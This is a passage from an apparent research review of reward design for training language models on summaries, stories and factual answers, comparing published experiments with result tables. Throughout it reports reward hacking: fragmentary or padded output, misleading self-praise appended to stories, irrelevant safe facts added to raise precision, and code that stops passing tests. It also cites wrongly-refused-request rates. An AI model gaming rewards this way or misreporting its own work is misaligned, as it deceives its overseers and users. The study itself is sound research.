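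Stories also received high ratings despite being repetitive. In one of the settings where answering immediately did better, 94% of the stories at the peak of training began with the same line. Anyone reading the whole collection would notice this, but a reward model that compares two responses to the same prompt cannot detect repetition across prompts.

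## Training experiments within one task

When a model trains on a reward that covers only some of a task's criteria, the neglected ones can get worse. Experiments on a single task show this most simply, because they rule out interference between tasks such as summarisation and story writing. They also help to distinguish real conflicts between criteria from faulty rewards. If a better reward improves both the rewarded criterion and the neglected one, improving one did not require sacrificing the other.

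### Rewarding word overlap

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a small network to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a human-written summary by counting the words that appear in the same order in both. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling words according to their probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other, and less probable if it scored lower.

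Five workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10. ROUGE-1, the first column of scores, counts shared words in any order.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human-written summaries | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward raised both overlap scores but made the summaries much harder to read, mostly because they ended in fragments. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix, ended with "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." It still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the summary from the imitation-trained network. Relevance also fell, even though word overlap is supposed to measure whether a summary has the right content.

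Training on both objectives solved the problem. Paulus and colleagues minimised

$$L = \gamma L_{\text{reward}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{imitation}},$$

with $\gamma = 0.9984$. The imitation loss mattered more than this weight suggests, because the two losses have very different scales. The combined method beat pure imitation on all four measures, so higher overlap did not require worse prose. Only the last point or two of ROUGE came at the readers' expense.

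With a different overlap score, ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

### Training too far against human preferences

A reward learned from people's choices can in principle reflect everything they value in a summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides good evidence that training on one such reward can improve summaries on several criteria at once. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. In separate ratings, the method improved accuracy, coherence, overall quality and, most of all, coverage of the post. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the trained models by about five percentage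 points, after which people still preferred the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The researchers trained a series of models against an early version of the reward model, varying the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a strong penalty, the summaries improved. As the researchers weakened it, the reward model predicted further gains, but people liked the summaries less. Eventually, the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people considered worse.

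The reward model had learned from comparisons of fairly ordinary summaries, so its scores became unreliable when training produced very different ones. ROUGE has the same weakness, but more severely. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score, selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner than selecting by the reward model, and at a much lower level. ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of pairs from imitation-trained models, but on only about 50% of pairs from the model trained on human feedback, which is no better than chance.

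Some of the reward model's faults were visible before it was used for training. It scored a correct summary above one that reversed who did what to whom 97.2% of the time. But when someone had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the new version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training a summariser on this reward could therefore make its summaries longer than readers want.

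### Rewarding entailment

A developer can also reward faithfulness directly. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a classifier that estimates the probability that an article entails a summary, meaning that the summary follows from it. Their reward was

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log P(x \text{ entails } y) \;-\; \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

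where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained starting model.

*Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) had already combined rewards for entailment and word overlap, and raters found its summaries more relevant and readable than those of an earlier system. But it compared each summary with the human-written reference, which may itself be wrong. Roit and colleagues compared each summary with the article instead, which matters for their dataset, XSum, because people judged only 23.6% of its reference summaries faithful.

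The table shows the results for an 11-billion-parameter model. For the human ratings, three workers answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries.

| | Starting model | Stronger penalty ($\alpha = 0.2$) | Weaker penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, according to the classifier | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| Faithful, according to people | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
| Good choice of content, according to people | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
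| Concise, according to people | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 44.8 | 41.8 |
| Share of words found in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The classifier was far more lenient than people, which is a reason not to judge a model by its own reward. But the gain was almost as large in human ratings (29 points) as in the classifier's (31 points). The drop in ROUGE is a minor concern because the reference summaries are so often unfaithful.

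Copying does not seem to explain the gain. The share of words found in the article rose by six points. On the trade-off curve that Ladhak and colleagues measured for headlines, six points of extra copying raised faithfulness by less than five points, even where the curve was steepest. The gain here was much larger, though the comparison is rough because the datasets differ. The summaries also contained few long copied passages.

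Training with the reward removed information from the summaries. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries for which the classifier's label changed during training with the stronger penalty, mostly from unfaithful to faithful. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a specific detail with a vaguer one, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". In 16, it had changed the main claim. People still thought that the choice of content had improved, probably because many of the missing details were unimportant or had no support in the article.

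With the same reward, a model with 220 million parameters learned to write summaries half as long as the references, whereas models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters changed the length of their summaries only slightly. So the severe loss of information came from combining this reward with a weak model, not from faithfulness alone.

The classifier's errors limit the method. Of the 100 summaries from the most faithful version, 39 were still unfaithful according to most raters. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition, such as calling a man named Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador when the article didn't give his job. The classifier accepted most of the faulty summaries. Roit and colleagues suspect that it sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the article, which would mean it rewarded factuality instead of faithfulness.

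Training on human preferences also makes summaries longer, while training for entailment makes them shorter. On Reddit posts, summaries from the model trained for entailment averaged 27 words, while the published summaries from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* averaged 37. The entailment classifier labelled 99.4% of the shorter set faithful and 94.6% of the longer set, but this comparison favours the entailment model because it was trained on the classifier's labels.

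### Rewarding four criteria

Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to improve summaries without neglecting any criterion. They used UniEval, an automatic evaluator that scores coherence, faithfulness (which it calls "consistency"), fluency and relevance separately. One version of their method uses the lowest of a summary's four scores as its reward, so training always targets whichever criterion is currently weakest. The other calculates a gradient for each score and combines the gradients with PCGrad, the projection method of Yu and colleagues.

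These are the results for BART-base on CNN/Daily Mail articles:

| Training | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance | QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.963 | 0.952 | 0.850 | 0.702 | 0.594 |
| Lowest score as reward | 0.955 | 0.958 | 0.894 | 0.734 | 0.555 |
| Projection | 0.959 | 0.960 | 0.896 | 0.750 | 0.556 |

With projection, relevance and fluency each rose by almost 0.05, while coherence fell by 0.004. By these figures, the four criteria hardly conflict. However, UniEval supplied both the reward and the scores in the first four columns, so the figures show that training worked but not that readers would notice an improvement.

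The QuestEval score, which was not part of the reward, fell. QuestEval checks whether the article answers questions generated from the summary, and whether the summary answers questions generated from the article. A lower score can therefore mean that summaries are less faithful or that they contain less of the article's content. Missing content seems more likely here, because training made the summaries shorter. One pair of summaries that Ryu and colleagues present as an improvement illustrates this loss of content. The original summary said that a man had stolen a phone from someone who lay dying in the street. The one written after training with projection omits that the victim was dying. It also opens by mentioning "the offence" before explaining what it was.

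The results on BillSum, a collection of American bills, are more encouraging. With projection, QuestEval scores rose slightly, even though BART's summaries shrank from 73 words to 37. Three people with experience of government documents also preferred the new summaries. On a five-point scale, their ratings rose from 3.81 to 4.42 for faithfulness and from 3.81 to 4.55 for choice of content. They judged summaries of only ten bills, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Shorter summaries may suit bills better than news articles, because the original summaries of bills were long.

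On BillSum, Ryu and colleagues also tested simpler ways of combining the four scores, using the larger BART model:

| Training | Coherence | Faithfulness | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Sum of the four rewards | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Sum of the four losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
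| Lowest score as reward | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| Projection | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

Training on the sum of the rewards severely reduced fluency. The average of the four scores also fell from 0.864 to 0.809, so the model did worse on the sum it was supposed to maximise. Because the other methods found summaries with a higher sum, the fault lay in the training process rather than in the choice of a sum as the goal. This is different from the theoretical weakness of weighted sums, which can favour an unbalanced text over a balanced one.

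The penalty for moving away from the starting model may be responsible. Adding four scores makes the reward about four times as large but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the penalty is relatively weaker. If each criterion has its own loss with its own penalty, as in the projection method, the balance stays the same. Adding the losses did work, coming within 0.008 of the more elaborate methods. This fits Kurin and colleagues' finding that a plain sum is often good enough when training is stable.

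### Longer stories and self-praise

Creative writing has no source text, so a reward model's preferences have even more influence. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on Chinese writing tasks with an ordinary reward model that gives each text one score. The trained model learned to write at length and to append explanations of how well its text met the user's requirements, even when the text didn't meet them. Some of its outputs early in training were gibberish.

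For comparison, they trained the same starting model with a generative reward model that reads two texts, writes principles for judging them, and scores both. The writing model produces 16 texts for each request, and the method picks one at random as a reference. Every text that scores higher than the reference receives an advantage of 1, and the others receive −1.

| Reward | Average length | Redundant explanation | In-house test | WritingBench |
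|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per text | 1,872 | 417 | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Comparison of two texts | 1,292 | 58 | 3.84 | 8.29 |

Self-praise and similar explanations made up more than a fifth of the average output from the model trained with the ordinary reward model, and they account for about 60% of the difference in length. That model still scored higher on WritingBench, a public benchmark, but not on the in-house test. Jia and colleagues report that the in-house test's evaluator agrees closely with human ratings.

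The reward model that caused these problems was the more accurate one on fixed pairs. On cultural and creative writing, its choices matched people's 64.7% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the generative model. This is another case in which benchmark accuracy was a poor guide to the results of training. The comparison does not show that generative reward models are always safer, because the two training runs also calculated advantages differently. The problem was also weaker when both methods started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. People saw no difference in 120 cases, and preferred the generative method's text in 28 and the ordinary method's in 18, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

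Newer models can exploit reward models too. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write stories. The reward was the score from the LitBench classifier, which Fein and colleagues had trained on readers' votes. This score kept rising during training, but the score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

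Their remedy is to change the reward during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent outputs and looks for recurring flaws that the reward model seems to encourage. Because it sees outputs for many prompts at once, it can detect repetition across stories. It can add a description of one flaw to a list each time. A judge checks every new output against the list and subtracts 0.5 from its reward for each flaw it finds. With these penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5.

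Repairing the reward model was less effective. In a separate experiment on mental-health counselling, Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on about 15,000 extra pairs that illustrated the habits they had found. The counselling model then learned mostly different ways to raise its score, and its benchmark results again rose and fell.

### When a story breaks the user's rules

Users often set conditions for creative writing, such as a word limit or a required opening line. A text can be well written and still break these rules. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, combined a reward model for writing quality with a language model that checks whether a text meets every condition. Their method subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from the reward of each text that fails, and chooses the penalty separately for each group of outputs:

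$$\delta \geq \frac{n\, r_{\max}^{\mathrm{vio}} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts in the group, $k$ is how many of them break a rule, $r_{\max}^{\mathrm{vio}}$ is the highest quality score among those $k$, and $\gamma$ is a safety margin. The formula ensures that every text that breaks a rule falls below the group's average and so gets a negative advantage in GRPO.

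Suppose three versions of the Aldermere newsletter item score 9, 8 and 2 for quality, and the second exceeds the word limit. The average is 6.3, so ordinary GRPO would reinforce the second version. With a margin of 1, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$. The rewards become 9, 4 and 2, and the average drops to 5, which puts the second version below average.

High quality cannot offset the penalty for breaking a rule. If two excellent texts that each score 8 are too long and a dull one that scores 5 is within the limit, the penalty rises to 6 and training reinforces the dull one. This is appropriate for a strict word limit, but less so for a vague instruction that the checker may misread. If every text in a group breaks a rule, the formula would divide by zero, so the method discards the group.

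Liao and colleagues compared several rewards on a 32-billion-parameter model. WritingBench measures writing quality, while ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rule-checking only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
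| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Each reward alone improved its own criterion and worsened the other. The paper's text gives the quality-only model's WritingBench score as 6.35 instead of 7.05, but either figure is an improvement. That model's outputs also grew to an average of more than 1,400 tokens, which makes a word limit hard to meet.

RLMR beat the original model on all three benchmarks and had better writing scores than the model trained on quality alone. The harm from single rewards was therefore not caused by an unavoidable conflict between writing well and following instructions. Part of the improvement came from a separate change, discarding groups of outputs that provide little information. Without that change, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench, only slightly more than the 7.13 for a plain average. Small differences on that benchmark call for caution, because Jia and colleagues'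 self-praising model also scored high on it. The penalty more clearly improved instruction following, where RLMR without the discarding still scored 77.8% and 87.1%.

### Precision and detail in long answers

Long factual answers can vary widely and still be acceptable, as stories can, but each statement has to be true, as in a summary. Rewarding factual precision, the share of an answer's statements that are correct, encourages a model to say less.

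Suppose a model could make ten statements in reply to a question. Five of them each have a 99% chance of being right, and the other five each have a 60% chance. If the model makes all ten, its expected precision is 79.5% and the reader gets about eight correct facts. If it makes only the five safer statements, expected precision rises to 99%, but the reader gets only about five correct facts. Precision doesn't count the useful facts that an answer leaves out. Counting them would require a complete list of relevant facts, which rarely exists for an open question.

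Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, proposed a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

An automatic checker splits the answer into $T$ statements, searches the web for evidence, and finds support for $F$ of them. The first term is approximately precision, and the second rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the answer better overall than the original model's answer, which discourages accurate but irrelevant answers.

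With the first term alone, an answer with ten statements, all correct, scores 0.91, while one with 40 correct statements out of 50 scores 0.78. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the scores are nearly equal, at 1.15 and 1.16. Because the bonus is logarithmic, the 41st correct statement adds much less than the second.

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

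| Training | Precision | Correct statements per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating the most precise of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Rewarding precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
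| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Training a model to imitate the most precise answers cut the number of correct statements by a quarter, as expected. Reinforcement learning on precision alone did not cause this drop. Adding 1 to the denominator probably helped, since an answer with only one correct statement scores just 0.5. Instead, the model learned to raise its score by adding safe facts of little relevance. In an early experiment, a model with almost no information about the lawyer Leon Wildes wrote that he was an immigration attorney, then added many correct statements about immigration law. Adding a reward for detail made this problem worse. Precision and detail rose, but GPT-4o's preference for the answers fell to 36.9%.

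Rewarding relevance largely solved the problem. When rewarded for both precision and relevance, the model improved on the original on all three measures. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model, so their preferred reward has no separate term for detail.

Detail and overall preference still conflicted somewhat. With all three rewards, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1 added 11 correct statements per answer but lowered the preference for the trained model from 51.8% to 45.7%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to renewed reward hacking, though some of it may reflect that readers do not always want more facts. No people checked the answers, so it is hard to separate these explanations.

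*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a score from a general preference model to its factual rewards for long answers. Chen and colleagues reward detail to discourage omissions, but this paper instead penalises excessive length to discourage padding.

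## Training experiments with faithful and creative tasks in one model

Experiments on a single task cannot show whether learning to write stories makes a model's summaries less faithful. In theory, a model can learn both tasks without a trade-off, but shared parameters and an imperfect reward could still cause training on one task to worsen performance on the other.

In the most direct test, Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei (*HARPO*, 2026) trained small language models on summarisation, question answering and creative writing together. Their method gives no credit for good writing to any output that contains a hallucination, and it gradually replaces creative prompts with prompts that call for faithfulness.

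### Good writing counts only without hallucinations

HARPO uses a generative reward model built from Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained it to mark the passages in an output that the source does not support, and to choose the better of two pieces of creative writing. Learning the second task lowered its F1 score for detecting hallucinations only from 78.4 to 78.1. F1 combines the share of hallucinated outputs the model finds with the share of outputs it flags that are actually hallucinated. Its agreement with people's preferences on a separate test rose from 57.3% to 59.9%, which is still low.

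The hallucination reward for an output $y$ is

$$R_{\text{hallu}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the reward model marks nothing,} \\ -\dfrac{|\hat S|}{|y|} & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $|\hat S|$ is the length of the marked passages and $|y|$ the length of the whole output. The writing reward, $R_{\text{creat}}$, comes from comparing the output with a reference answer on qualities such as helpfulness, conciseness and novelty. The total is a gated reward:

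$$R = R_{\text{hallu}} + \mathbb{1}[\hat S = \emptyset]\, R_{\text{creat}}.$$

If Ruth Pell's quotation takes up a tenth of a summary of the council notice, the summary scores −0.1, however lively it is. The gate stops good prose from making up for a failure, as RLMR's penalty for breaking the user's rules does.

Yu and colleagues compared the gate with a plain average of the two rewards, after rescaling the writing reward to between 0 and 1. The table shows the results of both methods for four imaginary summaries of one document, assuming that lively writing earns 1, dull writing earns 0, and hallucinations take up a tenth of the text. The advantages are those GRPO would calculate.

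| Summary | Plain average | Advantage | Gated reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and lively | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.0 | 1.49 |
| Faithful and dull | 0.50 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0.34 |
| Hallucinated and lively | 0.45 | −0.07 | −0.1 | −0.91 |
| Hallucinated and dull | −0.05 | −1.41 | −0.1 | −0.91 |

Both rewards always rank the faithful summaries first, because a single marked passage lowers the hallucination reward from 1 to below 0, and even the best possible writing score cannot make up the difference. The plain average is therefore less vulnerable to well-written hallucinations than most weighted sums, but it hardly discourages them, whereas the gate does so strongly. If all the summaries in a group contain hallucinations, the average can still be highest for the liveliest one, while the gated reward is highest for the one with the smallest share of unsupported text.

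The formula also applies to stories, in which almost nothing has support in the prompt. Yu and colleagues do not explain how the reward model handles this. If it marked every invented character as a hallucination, no story would receive the writing reward. Creative-writing scores rose during training, so the model presumably marks few invented characters this way.

The other part of the method is the schedule. At step $t$ of $T$, the share of creative prompts is

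$$r(t) = 0.9\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi t}{2T}\right) + 0.05.$$

It starts at 95%, is still about 69% halfway through, and ends at 5%.

### Five versions of the same model

Yu and colleagues tested the models on summaries of 831 documents, answers to 2,556 questions about supplied documents, 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 difficult general requests. The last two sets come from a public benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2.0. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

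| Training | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers | Creative writing | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Plain average | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 | 12.35 |

As critics of a single criterion would expect, training on one reward alone improved one task and worsened the other. Training on the hallucination reward nearly eliminated hallucinated summaries but lowered the creative-writing score by more than 40%. Training on the writing reward more than doubled that score but also more than tripled the share of summaries with hallucinations. The two models also trained on different prompts, so the reward is not the only difference between them.

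However, the writing reward did not make the model hallucinate more in every task. Hallucinated answers fell from about 84 to 68 out of 2,556, which could be due to chance. Length may explain part of the contrast, because the writing-only model's summaries kept getting longer throughout training, giving it more chances to add unsupported claims.

The plain average beat the original model on creative writing and on both measures of hallucination, so even a simple fixed sum improved faithfulness and creativity together. HARPO produced far fewer hallucinated summaries than the plain average, about 9 against 31. It scored slightly lower on question answering and creative writing, but those differences are too small to mean much.

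The larger difference is in the General column, where training on the plain average halved the original score and HARPO raised it slightly. Training on the hallucination reward alone caused a similar drop. Yu and colleagues do not explain this, and they ran each experiment only once, so an unlucky training run could be responsible.

HARPO also improved all four scores on each of the other four models tested, which had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. On the largest, the share of hallucinated summaries fell from 4.93% to 1.56% and the creative-writing score rose from 33.76 to 41.43. The writing gains were sometimes tiny, such as from 2.33 to 2.66 on one 3-billion-parameter model. Yu and colleagues tried the alternative rewards only on Qwen3-4B.

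The hallucination rates need particular caution because they were measured with the same reward model used in training. On summaries that people had checked, this model detected only 61% of those with hallucinations, although 81% of the summaries it flagged did contain them. A summariser trained with this reward may learn to make the kinds of error the reward model misses. In Roit and colleagues' experiment, the classifier that supplied the reward was also far more lenient than people. The true rate for HARPO could therefore be well above 1.08%.

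The writing scores may exaggerate the gains over the original model, because the reward model learned its writing preferences from Arena-Hard-v2.0, the same benchmark whose evaluation procedure produced the scores. This overlap should matter less for the comparison between HARPO and the plain average, since both used that reward model.

### What comes last

Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with the prompts in different orders:

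| Order of prompts | Hallucinated summaries | Hallucinated answers | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mixture throughout | 4.09% | 1.17% | 23.65 |
| Faithful tasks first, creative last | 9.64% | 1.72% | 34.30 |
| Creative first, faithful tasks last (HARPO) | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54 |

The model improved most on the tasks it was trained on last, so neither order is better for every purpose. When creative writing came last, the model hallucinated in more summaries than it had before any training, but its writing score was the highest of the three.

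HARPO's order beat the fixed mixture on all three measures, but the amount of creative data may account for some of the difference. HARPO's schedule averages about 62% creative prompts, while a fixed mixture in proportion to the training collection would contain 45%.

It is also hard to tell from these results how much the gate contributed, because no experiment in the paper changes only the gate. The plain-average model used the same training data as HARPO, but Yu and colleagues do not say in what order. If it used a fixed mixture, it did slightly better on all three measures than the fixed mixture in the table, and HARPO's advantage in summaries must come from the order. If it used HARPO's schedule, the gate may explain the drop in hallucinated summaries from 3.73% to 1.08%.

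In an earlier Huawei experiment, reported in *Omni-Thinker*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, coding, question answering and creative writing, with creative writing last. The rewards came from automatic checks for the first three tasks and from a language model's comparisons of pieces of writing for the fourth. The researchers also trained a separate copy of the model on each task and measured how its scores on the other tasks changed. From these changes, they predicted that the best training order would be coding, mathematics, question answering and then writing.

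| Training | Mathematics | Question answering | Coding | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5 | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Question answering only | 55.1 | 51.3 | 30.5 | 63.0 |
| Creative writing only | 56.0 | 42.0 | 30.1 | 78.3 |
| All four mixed | 54.8 | 48.8 | 32.1 | 83.0 |
| All four in the predicted best order | 60.4 | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |

Training on question answering alone made creative writing much worse, but training on all four tasks produced better writing than training on writing alone. So a creative task can benefit from being trained in the same model as tasks that have right answers. The order of the tasks made little difference to writing, where Li and colleagues report a standard deviation of about two points, but it mattered more for the other tasks.

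Their explanation concerns entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next words. Training on mathematics and coding lowered entropy on every task, and training on creative writing raised it. The change depended more on the training task than on the task the model was doing. This is evidence that the model does not fully separate its behaviour by prompt, because training on one kind of text changed how it wrote the others.

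A further test, which varied the sampling temperature during training, supports this explanation. Changing the temperature has an effect similar to raising or lowering entropy. When Li and colleagues trained the model on creative writing at a temperature of 0.1 instead of 1, its writing score rose from 78.3 to 82.5. Its question-answering score fell from 51.4 to 13.9 when they trained it on that task at 1.2 instead of 1. Question answering also scored lower than predicted when the model was trained on writing first.

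Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model in the same order and found that creative writing did little harm to the skills trained before it. The final writing stage raised the writing score from 81.8 to 86.5, left question answering unchanged at 62.3, and lowered mathematics from 59.9 to 57.7. The earlier question-answering stage had lowered mathematics more, from 66.5 to 59.9. A short return to mathematics training after the writing stage brought that score back to 66.0, with limited changes elsewhere.

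To find out why, Ding and colleagues identified the most active tenth of the neurons in each layer for each task. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets), the neurons for mathematics and question answering overlapped by 0.52, while those for creative writing overlapped with the other tasks by only 0.26 to 0.30. Tasks that rely on the same neurons seem to interfere more. Yet the overall gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly perpendicular. The nearly perpendicular changes that Zhu and colleagues measured therefore do not rule out interference, because conflicts in some parts of a network can cancel out agreement in others.

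Training on creative writing last worked well in these two experiments but badly for summaries in HARPO. This is probably because summaries and stories are both free prose, so a habit of adding detail can easily carry over from one to the other. A mathematical solution or a short answer leaves less room for added detail. HARPO's figures fit this explanation, since putting creative writing last made hallucinated summaries about nine times as common but hallucinated answers less than twice as common. Cai and colleagues' experiment gives another reason to doubt a general rule about training order, because their model lost much more when it trained on mathematics before chat than in the opposite order.

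### Separate rewards for separate tasks

Both of HARPO's rewards come from one reward model. In 2024, Xu and colleagues at Meta divided training more thoroughly, using a method called constrained generative policy optimisation (CGPO). They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on five tasks: general chat, following instructions, mathematics and coding, engaging conversation, and responding safely to harmful requests. Each task had its own prompts, checks and training settings. For example, the settings for mathematics and coding allowed more attempts per prompt and a larger departure from the starting model than those for general chat.

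CGPO first puts the scores on a common scale by comparing each output $y$ with a baseline response $\bar y$ to the same prompt:

$$R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big).$$

In CGPO, the resulting score estimates the probability that the output $y$ is better than the baseline, which makes scores more comparable between tasks. Separate programs or language models, called judges, then check whether the output meets conditions such as giving the right answer to a mathematics problem. In one version of CGPO, an output that fails any check gets a reward of zero. The training step still adds the tasks' gradients using fixed weights, so the tasks have separate rewards but share parameters.

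For one problem whose answer was −15, the reward model gave 4.75 to a solution that ended in 15 and 4.59 to a correct one, so without the checks, training would have favoured the wrong solution.

The comparison method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO) with one reward model trained on all the preference data combined. The table gives results for two versions of CGPO, one that adjusts the probabilities of all sampled outputs according to their rewards and one that imitates the best output that passes the checks. "Unaided" coding tests include no worked examples in the prompt.

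| Test | Before this training | PPO, one reward model | CGPO, all outputs | CGPO, best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 (chat) | 13.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 18.8 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
| MATH | 44% | 46% | 48% | 47% |
| HumanEval, unaided coding | 15% | 0.6% | 76% | 70% |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70% | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| MBPP, unaided coding | 51% | 0.2% | 63% | 57% |
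| MBPP, four examples | 57% | 62% | 62% | 58% |
| Wrongly refused requests | 16% | 12% | 4% | 12% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the PPO model's collapse on coding without examples to reward hacking. The model could still program, since it did well when the prompt contained four examples, but it may have stopped presenting its code in a form the tests could use. The large gap between the original model's two HumanEval scores also suggests that presentation mattered.

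CGPO's results may come from its judges rather than from giving each task its own reward. When the researchers removed the judges but kept the tasks separate, unaided coding performance began to decline after about 180 training steps, much as it had under PPO. Mathematics still improved, but by less. No experiment kept the judges and merged the rewards, so the benefit of separating the tasks remains unknown.

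CGPO used a single helpfulness reward model to score chat, instruction-following, mathematics and coding. Xu and colleagues chose this because preferences on those tasks were positively correlated, and they expected pooled data to produce a better reward model than separate training would. A third version of CGPO, with the same rewards and judges but a different training algorithm, scored 18.1 on AlpacaEval-2 and 16.8 on Arena-Hard, both lower than PPO. The choice of algorithm can therefore outweigh the advantages of the rest of the design. None of the five tasks was specifically summarisation or fiction, so CGPO provides only indirect evidence about the conflict between them.

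### The same extra reward can help one task and hurt another

A more recent experiment shows that a uniform rule can suit one task and not another, even when each task has its own main reward. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, coding, following instructions and writing. The main reward for mathematics was correctness, and the main reward for writing was the weighted share of checklist items that the text met. Every task also had a reward for staying within a suitable length, and writing had another from a reward model.

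A gate counted an extra reward in full if the main reward was at least 0.5, and otherwise capped it at the main reward. On the 4-billion-parameter model, removing all the extra rewards raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. On the other two models, removing them raised the mathematics score by more than 7 points and lowered the writing score by more than 4.

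The gate did not prevent an extra reward from outweighing the main one. Suppose one story meets 90% of its checklist but is twice the suitable length, so its length reward is 0, while another meets 60% and has a length reward of 1. Both pass the gate. If the two rewards are simply added, the weaker story scores 1.6 and the stronger one 0.9.

Leng and colleagues standardised each reward within a group of outputs. This magnifies small differences, so a trivial difference in length can count for more than a mistake. When all the answers in a group are correct, only the extra reward separates them. If all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and one has a length reward 0.01 below the others, that answer ends up 2.47 below the group's average. In a group with four right and four wrong answers, each wrong one ends up only 1.87 below.

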